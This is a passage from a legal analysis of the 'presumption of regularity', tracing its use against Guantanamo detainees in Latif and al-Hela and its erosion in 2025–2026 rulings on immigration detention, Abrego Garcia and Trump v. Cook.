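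The panel left several questions open. Ali had chosen not to rely on the Suspension Clause, so Millett did not decide whether it limits the presumption. She thought the trial court was wrong to say that the Due Process Clause never applies at Guantanamo, but she also rejected Ali's position that it always applies in full. In her view, courts should consider each procedural protection separately, but Ali had not made that narrower argument.

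### The presumption in al-Hela's case

The courts applied the presumption to Abdulsalam al-Hela, a Yemeni tribal sheikh and businessman who had worked with his country's security service. He disappeared on a business trip to Cairo in September 2002 and arrived at Guantanamo in 2004. The government said he had used his official contacts to obtain false papers for members of al Qaeda and allied groups, and had helped them travel. Judge Royce Lamberth denied his petition in January 2019. Lamberth ruled that intelligence reports and interrogation reports as a whole were "entitled to the presumption of regularity".

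Many of the reports relied on anonymous sources, some of whom were repeating what others had told them. In his first appeal, *Al Hela v. Trump* (D.C. Cir. 2020), Al-Hela objected to this layered hearsay under the Suspension Clause. Judge Neomi Rao replied that intelligence reports receive the presumption even when they contain layered hearsay. This went further than *Latif*, because the earlier opinions left it unclear which intelligence documents qualify for it.

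The presumption could still cover only the last step in the chain of hearsay. Suppose a villager tells a trader that al-Hela supplied a false passport, and the trader tells an American officer. A judge who presumes the officer's report accurate accepts that the trader said this. The judge must still ask whether the trader understood the villager, and whether the villager knew the facts and told the truth. Besides relying on the presumption, Rao wrote that layered hearsay was acceptable if the trial judge had checked that the underlying sources gave reasonably specific information about who did what and where, and she found no clear error in Lamberth's review.

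Lamberth excluded or refused to rely on some hearsay in the government's documents because it was unreliable or insufficiently corroborated, as the presumption allowed.

Al-Hela's case raised a dispute much closer to Latif's. Al-Hela was the only live witness at his hearing, and parts of his testimony conflicted with earlier statements that officials had attributed to him. He argued that those statements must have been mistranslated. Lamberth preferred the earlier versions. According to the full D.C. Circuit's later account, he cited "an array of evidence" for rejecting the claim of mistranslation, so he did not treat the presumption as enough to settle the dispute. The account does not show whether he would have reached the same conclusion without the presumption. The episode suggests that Latif might have gained little by testifying, which Brown had wanted him to do.

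### What the full court decided in 2023

Rao's panel had also held that the Due Process Clause does not protect foreign prisoners at Guantanamo. The full D.C. Circuit set that ruling aside and agreed to rehear al-Hela's due process claims. He now argued that the Constitution prohibited the presumption. In its brief, the U.S. government (2021) argued that he had forfeited this argument and that, even if he had not, the "presumption of accuracy" was constitutional.

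In the D.C. Circuit's *Al-Hela v. Biden* (2023), Judge Robert Wilkins agreed that al-Hela had not raised the point before the three-judge panel and that the court could have refused to consider it. But the court had granted the rehearing to decide whether due process entitled him to relief, so Wilkins used his discretion to answer the question.

All ten judges who took part rejected al-Hela's challenges to the trial court's procedures. Six assumed, without deciding, that the Due Process Clause applied and found that Lamberth's procedures, including his use of the presumption, satisfied it. The other four, including Henderson, would have held that the clause did not apply.

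Judge Tatel, who had dissented in *Latif*, was one of the six and did not write separately. He may not have changed his mind. His dissent argued that the court should not adopt the presumption, while the question in al-Hela's case was whether the Constitution forbade a rule that the court had adopted more than a decade earlier.

Wilkins applied the test from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Under that test, a court weighs the individual's interest, the risk of error under the existing procedure, the likely value of extra safeguards, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government. Wilkins accepted that al-Hela had a substantial interest in his freedom, but upheld the presumption because he thought it added little risk of error and spared the government a great burden.

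Wilkins thought the risk was low mainly because *Latif* distinguished between an accurate record and a true statement, and because Lamberth had examined the government's documents and given al-Hela chances to question their accuracy. The distinction is more useful for accusations by other people, which made up much of the case against al-Hela, than for a confession that the prisoner denies making. Latif had denied making his, but Wilkins did not discuss the difference.

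Wilkins wrote that without the presumption, the government would have to bring authors to court from all over the world for dozens of reports. He doubted that this would often uncover a serious mistake. Al-Hela and a group supporting him had pointed to transcription and other errors in government records. Wilkins acknowledged that the records were not infallible, but he thought the burden of calling every author far outweighed the benefit.

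This comparison leaves out the trial judges who, before *Latif*, had weighed such reports without presuming them accurate or requiring every author to testify. Without the presumption, the government might have offered more evidence about some reports, but it would not have had to call every author as a witness.

Wilkins was also weighing the effort of checking every report when a prisoner may dispute only a few. Suppose the government relies on 50 reports and one contains a serious recording error. Summoning all 50 authors to find the error would be wasteful. But if it is in an account of the prisoner's own interview, he may be able to point to it, and the court could ask for that interviewer's notes or testimony. Wilkins rejected only abolishing the presumption "altogether". He did not consider a rule that would withhold the presumption when the original notes were available or when the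 prisoner swore that he had never made the statement.

Wilkins did not settle the uncertainty *Latif* had left about what it takes to rebut the presumption. He quoted the Supreme Court's usual "clear evidence" formula, but then wrote that a prisoner can rebut the presumption by showing that a report is inconsistent with itself or with other evidence. Some inconsistencies are not enough, since the *Latif* majority had found the presumption unrebutted even though the Report conflicted with the hospital's letter. Wilkins did not say how serious an inconsistency must be.

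Al-Hela had argued that the government should have to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, as states must when they commit someone to a mental hospital. Wilkins upheld the preponderance standard, reasoning that the danger of wrongly releasing an enemy fighter justified making the prisoner share the risk of error "nearly equally" with society. But if a prisoner needs clear evidence to defeat a disputed report, he carries much more than half the risk of a mistake in it. Wilkins dealt with the presumption and the burden of proof separately and did not address how they work together.

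### Limits on the 2023 ruling

The safeguards in al-Hela's case were unusually extensive. His lawyers received most of the classified evidence, but their security clearances were not high enough for all of it. For the rest, Lamberth made the government justify each redaction and write substitutes that conveyed as much as possible. The government withdrew some documents instead of revealing more, and agreed not to rely on redacted passages to support the detention. Lamberth considered only a handful of items that the lawyers never saw. According to the government's lawyer, he relied on such items four times, each time to judge whether a source was credible, and in one of those instances he found that the source was not credible.

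Wilkins called the question about this secret evidence "close" and doubted that "anything less" than the safeguards as a whole "would suffice". He added that a ruling of this kind would apply only to al-Hela's case and to others in which the trial judge used "materially indistinguishable" procedures. A prisoner in Latif's position could try to use that limit by arguing that a presumption is harder to justify when his lawyer has only a few partly legible pages and cannot see the context of the disputed statements.

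Prisoners might also draw an argument from Wilkins's treatment of hearsay. He accepted that hearsay is compatible with due process if the trial judge carefully considers whether it is "the most reliable available evidence". When the government has an interviewer's notes, a summary written from them may not meet that description. Wilkins did not apply this condition to the presumption, but a prisoner could use it to ask for the notes before the court decides whether the presumption applies.

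A new challenge under the Suspension Clause would probably be difficult. The full court reinstated the panel's rulings on that clause, including its rejection of al-Hela's objection to layered hearsay. Since al-Hela had not attacked the presumption itself before the panel, those rulings did not fully resolve the question Latif's lawyers had put to the Supreme Court. But Wilkins thought the two clauses offered similar protection in these cases, and *Latif* remains binding on later panels.

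### How much difference the presumption has made

| Prisoner | Disputed evidence | Did the courts apply the presumption? | Visible effect on the result | Did he rebut it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latif | A summary of his own interview | Yes, on appeal | Helped overturn his victory | No, according to the majority |
| Alsabri | Interrogation reports and captured papers | The appeal court did not mention it | None | The question did not arise |
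| Ali | His stay at a guesthouse and an early admission | Unclear | None | No ruling |
| Al-Hela | Reports from anonymous sources and his own earlier statements | Yes | Uncertain, because the trial judge also relied on other evidence | No |

Of these four cases, the presumption clearly mattered only in Latif's. This weakly supports Brown's prediction that it would seldom matter much. Four cases are too few to measure the presumption's influence, and a trial judge who applies it may never explain what he would have done without it.

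Prisoners also lost for reasons unrelated to whether interrogation reports accurately recorded what they said. In *Alsabri*, the court applied the preponderance standard, allowed hearsay and judged the evidence as a whole. It also regarded a stay at an al Qaeda guesthouse as powerful evidence of membership. In *Hussain v. Obama* (2013), the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument that a prisoner must have taken part in fighting to be detained, as the panel in al-Hela's case later noted.

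Prisoners could still win after *Latif* despite the presumption. In *Gul v. Biden* (2021), for example, a trial judge ruled for an Afghan prisoner.

Some of the effects of *Latif* may never appear in a ruling, because a prisoner who concedes his case leaves no decision about whether a particular report was accurate. According to a separate opinion by Judge Raymond Randolph in *Ali v. Trump*, lawyers for a prisoner named Qassim disputed the government's allegations but formally conceded that he could not win under the existing legal standards. They complained that he could not see and confront the evidence against him. But the concession concerned the rules as a whole, so it does not show that the presumption discouraged him.

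Secrecy also prevents a reliable count. In January 2012, the D.C. Circuit first released *Suleiman v. Obama* as a one-page notice that the opinion was classified, then issued a related opinion or order eleven days later. The court released its judgment in *Obaydullah v. Obama* (2012) while officials were still reviewing the opinion for classified material. *Alsabri* remained sealed for six days, but the public version has no redactions. Even when an opinion is public, readers may not be able to see the report a judge applied the presumption to or the evidence a prisoner used to challenge it.

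The judges have had trouble following the evidence. Wilkins complained that the government had not told the full court how Lamberth ruled on each request to withhold documents. The trial court's docket at first omitted some closed hearings, and the exhibit list did not identify which secret exhibits Lamberth had considered. The full court eventually reassembled the record with help from the trial court and the government.

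## When courts stop presuming that officials acted properly

Latif tried to rebut the presumption of regularity by pointing to mistakes in one document. In 2025 and 2026, some federal judges outside the Guantanamo cases withheld the presumption because they had come to distrust what the government told courts in general. Judge Paul Friedman, who had once presumed the government's documents authentic in *Almerfedi*, wrote in August 2025 that in just six months President Donald Trump "may have forfeited the right to such a presumption of regularity." Just Security, an online law and policy journal, quotes this and similar remarks by other judges in its study *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025).

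When courts stop presuming that officials acted properly, a judge can doubt an official's statement before anyone has found a mistake in it. That could help a prisoner like Latif, who could not read enough of the Report to find all its errors. It could also lead a judge to reject an accurate record because other officials behaved badly in other cases.

### Records, motives and lawyers' statements

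Courts use the term "presumption of regularity" for several assumptions. In *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity*, Gavoor and Platt call it "an imprecise principle" that judges apply in varying ways. In *When Government Gets It Right*, Kranz (2025) distinguishes between trusting an agency's account of how it reached a decision, of what record it relied on, and of why it decided as it did. A slightly different division is more useful for comparing the recent cases with *Latif*.

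| What the judge presumes | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An official record is accurate | The Report correctly summarizes Latif's interview | Mistakes in that record, or in others from the same office |
| An official's stated reason is the real one | Officers arrested a man because he was dangerous, not because of his opinions | Suspicious timing, threats, or a reason that officials came up with later |
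| A government lawyer's statement to the court is true | The interview notes confirm the Report | Contradictions, omissions or earlier false statements |

Evidence against one of these assumptions may not weaken the others. Officers can keep an accurate record of an arrest they made for an improper reason. A lawyer who has misled a judge can still attach a genuine document to a brief. Latif never accused his interviewers of a bad motive, so proof that other officials had acted out of spite would not have helped him much.

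Sometimes, though, a false statement in court suggests a problem with the records behind it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Under Trump, DOJ Makes Errors in Court, Testing Judges' Patience*, some former Justice Department employees say new policies have discouraged lawyers from challenging the accuracy of what agencies tell them. A lawyer who doesn't check an agency's information will repeat any mistakes in it to the judge.

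### Rulings on detention and deportation

In February 2026, Judge Christine O'Hearn of the federal trial court in New Jersey was hearing a habeas petition from a man who said immigration officers were holding him unlawfully. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved him to New York instead of releasing him, and O'Hearn accused the government of defying her orders, according to the investigative news organization ProPublica. She wrote that the presumption had been "undeniably eroded in this jurisdiction and across the country", citing repeated violations of court orders in her district and elsewhere. In response, according to Law & Crime, she said she would "no longer blindly accept statements of fact" from the government unless someone with personal knowledge made them under oath.

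O'Hearn required the government to produce a person who knew the facts and would take responsibility for them, though she did not presume that the government was lying. A similar demand in Latif's case might have led the government to produce the interviewer or the interpreter. But O'Hearn's rule covered what the government told her during a lawsuit, not how much weight to give an intelligence report that officials had written years earlier.

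An oath is also an imperfect safeguard. The Just Security study includes cases in which judges found that officials had given them false or misleading sworn declarations. In one, the judge complained of having twice relied on false information, to the detriment of someone at risk of serious harm.

Judge Lauren King took a narrower approach in an immigration detention case in Washington state. She wrote that "numerous factual errors" in the government's filings and its "conflicting representations" had dislodged the presumption in that case. Her ruling is the closer comparison with *Latif* because she needed only the papers before her to reach it. In *Latif*, Judge Brown also found errors in the government's evidence but thought them too minor to matter. ProPublica doesn't report each error King found, so the errors in the two cases may have differed greatly in seriousness.

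ProPublica describes government documentation that listed a detainee's conviction for marijuana possession in 2009, when he would have been four years old. Like the typing error in *Al Mutairi*, the mistake came to light because someone could check it against another fact.

In several other immigration cases in the Just Security study, judges believed the government's records over its explanation. Officials defended a detention under one provision of immigration law, although their paperwork showed that they had been using another. One judge refused to credit an ICE official's assertion because the notice recording the custody decision contradicted it. Brown had thought the Report more trustworthy because its writers did not expect a court case. These rulings partly support her, since a record made before a lawsuit can be better evidence than an argument made during one. They also support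 Latif's reliance on his intake form, which an official filled out at about the same time as the Report.

ProPublica described two rulings on the government's reasons for detaining someone. In March 2026, Judge James Patrick Hanlon of Indiana ordered ICE to release Salah Sarsour, a lawful US resident and president of the Islamic Society of Milwaukee. Sarsour's lawyers said the government had arrested him to suppress his speech. The Justice Department invoked the presumption and said the arrest was part of an effort against terrorism, but Hanlon rejected that argument. In Ohio, Judge Michael Barrett ordered another man's release because the government had offered no reasonable argument that he was likely to flee. Barrett did not need to find that officials had been dishonest, because presuming that they acted in good faith does not give them a reason to detain someone.

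The best-documented loss of trust came in the case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia. In 2025 the government sent him to El Salvador despite an immigration court's order forbidding it, which it admitted was unlawful. On 10 April the Supreme Court upheld the part of Judge Paula Xinis's order that required officials to "facilitate" his release. When Xinis asked the next day where Abrego Garcia was, the government's lawyer could not tell her and had no personal knowledge of any steps to bring him back. On 15 April she wrote that officials appeared to have "done nothing at all", and ordered them to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. A week later she found that their objections to these demands reflected a "willful and bad faith refusal to comply".

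Abrego Garcia returned to the United States on 6 June. At a hearing in July, Xinis told the government's lawyers, "You have taken the presumption of regularity and you've destroyed it in my view." Her distrust had grown over three months of dealing with the same officials and lawyers, and it mostly concerned evasion, not inaccurate records. Well before that hearing, it had led her to order officials to testify, although the presumption can prevent a person from questioning them at all. Abrego Garcia left voluntarily for Spain in November 2026, according to Vance (2026), in *When Judges Can No Longer Trust The Justice Department*.

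### How many cases there are

Just Security sorted court rulings and remarks since January 2025 into three categories: concerns that the government had disobeyed court orders, distrust of the information it gave judges, and findings that an agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious," meaning it lacked adequate reasons. The totals rose quickly during the study's first two months.

| Date of the count | Disobeying orders | Distrust of information | Arbitrary and capricious decisions |
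|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2025 | 16 | More than 35 | 52 |
| 15 October 2025 | 20 | More than 40 | 58 |
| 20 November 2025 | 26 | More than 60 | 68 |

Just Security published a fourth edition in March 2026, and the Just Security website now lists a fifth.

Adding the three columns together could count the same lawsuit more than once. The third column is the weakest evidence that officials' statements are unreliable, because an agency can tell the truth and still give poor reasons for a decision. The second is the most relevant to *Latif*, although it includes dozens of findings about improper motives as well as findings about false information.

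The researchers' count is too low in some respects because it covers only conduct that came to a court's attention and omits some judges' criticism of prosecutors that did not fit the categories. It also includes rulings that did not last. Chief Judge James Boasberg found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt over flights to El Salvador, but a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit vacated his order in August 2025. The full court declined to rehear the case that November, though six of its eleven judges suggested that the panel had been wrong. The researchers also took a side, writing that more judges would "rightfully conclude" that the administration had forfeited the presumption's full protection.

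ProPublica published a separate review on 28 July 2026. Its reporters looked at hundreds of cases since Trump's return to office in which judges had criticized Justice Department lawyers, and found more than 40 in which the judge explicitly mentioned the presumption. About half came from a group of districts that includes Washington, Maryland and Virginia, where challengers file many of the lawsuits against the administration and Democratic nominees often hear them. But Trump appointed Hanlon, and George W. Bush appointed Barrett. Another Trump appointee, Judge Mary McElroy of Rhode Island, wrote in May 2026 that the presumption "no longer holds" after finding that prosecutors had withheld information and misrepresented facts to obtain children's medical records.

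The surveys establish that many judges, including some appointed by Trump, have lost confidence in what the government tells them, but neither total shows how likely any particular statement is to be false. ProPublica started with cases in which a judge had already criticized the government, and Bloomberg Government notes that many of the administration's legal fights proceed without incident. Sixty cases of distrust would be 6% of 1,000 lawsuits but only 0.6% of 10,000. On the other hand, judges notice only some of the false statements they receive.

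### What the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Cook*

In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He wrote that there was "reason to believe" she had made false statements on mortgage agreements by naming two homes as her main residence. A statute lets a President remove a governor only "for cause". A trial judge ordered that Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order.

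In *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court refused the government's application on 29 June 2026, by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on what he called a "narrow ground", that the statute entitled Cook to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before the President removed her. A social media post demanding her resignation was not enough, because she should have received some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. Roberts also rejected the government's claim that courts could not review the President's reasons, and wrote that "cause" had to meet a substantial threshold. He did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud or whether Trump had cause to remove her.

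The majority never used the phrase "presumption of regularity". The passage that drew attention quoted a 2019 case in which the Court found that the Commerce Department had given a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. Roberts repeated that review is "deferential" but that judges need not "exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". He was explaining why courts must be able to distinguish a real reason for removing a governor from an excuse to install a more agreeable one.

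Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* argues that this passage extended the Court's skepticism from agencies to the President. Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent gives that reading some support. Thomas quoted *Chemical Foundation*, the 1926 case about German patents, to argue that the Court had to presume both the validity of Trump's reasons and the facts behind them. Roberts instead wrote that courts could "assess the validity and sufficiency" of the charges once Cook had answered them.

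The article also acknowledges a narrower reading, in which the Court set a high standard for "cause" but did not approve inquiries into the President's motives. It treats even this reading as a rejection of the presumption, but the opinion does not go that far. Roberts refused to let the President's stated reason end the case, but he did not say who must prove the disputed facts or how strong the proof must be. A court could still begin by presuming those facts and allow Cook to rebut them. Roberts also did not rely on the government's conduct in other lawsuits, so *Cook* does not endorse Friedman's suggestion that an administration can forfeit the presumption altogether.

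### Arguments for continued deference

Justice Department spokesperson Kiersten Pels rejected the criticism of the department's lawyers, telling ProPublica that the department "stands firmly behind" their professionalism and good faith. She also pointed to the government's successful appeal of an order by Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui. Faruqui had criticized prosecutors in Washington for obtaining an indictment from a local grand jury after failing to get one in federal court, writing that "the irregular is now the regular". The court's chief judge overruled his order.

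In the argument over Cook's removal, Solicitor General John Sauer called the presumption "one of the strongest traditions in this Court's jurisprudence" and said courts had consistently declined to examine a President's subjective motives. In an earlier case about Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, a Justice Department brief quoted by Balls & Strikes linked the presumption to "the respect due the head of a coordinate branch", which is close to Brown's argument from comity.

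Some judges and scholars fear that courts are applying a special rule to one President. In a 2025 dissent from a Fifth Circuit ruling on deportations under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime statute, Judge Andrew Oldham wrote that the majority seemed to give Trump "a presumption of irregularity", according to *Trump's Justice Department Lose Credibility With Some Federal Judges* (Rubin, 2025). The law professor Adrian Vermeule criticized *Cook* for similar reasons. In The New Digest's *Cooking Up A Mess*, he asked what standard of proof would apply if Cook disputed the President's facts, and whether a trial judge with no experience of executive management should second-guess the President.

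Vermeule's question about proof is a good one, and the *Latif* majority left much the same question open. His point about experience is more persuasive for a decision about who is fit to help run a central bank than for a dispute about what someone said or signed. Oldham's objection is strong against a judge who disbelieves everything an administration says, but much weaker against King, who relied on errors in the case before her, or O'Hearn, who asked only for the sworn, first-hand evidence that courts routinely expect from other parties.

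### Respect, reliability and interrogation reports

If the presumption depends on proven reliability, as Tatel thought, an office that repeatedly gets things wrong can lose it and should also be able to earn it back. The evidence has to concern the same office, the same task and roughly the same period as the report in question. ICE's mistakes in 2026 are a reason to check what ICE says about its detainees, but they are almost no evidence about the people who interviewed Latif in December 2001. Errors in other interrogation reports from that winter would be far better evidence.

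Basing the presumption on comity, as Brown did, may make it less vulnerable to evidence of officials' mistakes, but does not protect it from every kind of misconduct. In an April 2025 ruling on Abrego Garcia, Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson of the Fourth Circuit wrote that the courts' respect for the executive "must be reciprocated by the Executive's respect for the courts". On that view, officials weaken their claim to deference mainly by defying judges, whether or not their records are accurate. An agency that ignored court orders but kept excellent files would lose the benefit of comity even though its files still deserved some trust, while an obedient agency with unreliable files would keep that benefit.

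The recent cases have developed largely apart from *Latif*. Roberts did not cite it in *Cook*, and on this point Thomas relied on *Chemical Foundation* and a case about selective prosecution. ProPublica does not mention *Latif* in its account of the detention rulings. *Latif* did not control those rulings because O'Hearn, King, Hanlon and Barrett sit outside the D.C. Circuit and were not hearing Guantanamo cases. For the same reason, their rulings do not change a Washington trial judge's obligation to apply *Latif* to a Guantanamo prisoner's petition.

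Such a prisoner could make more limited use of them. In Latif's appeal, the government claimed that the interviewers' notes confirmed the Report. That claim was a lawyer's statement about a record. The *Latif* presumption covers the record itself and does not require a judge to accept the lawyer's statement. A judge who had lost confidence in such statements could still presume the Report accurate but insist on reading the notes.
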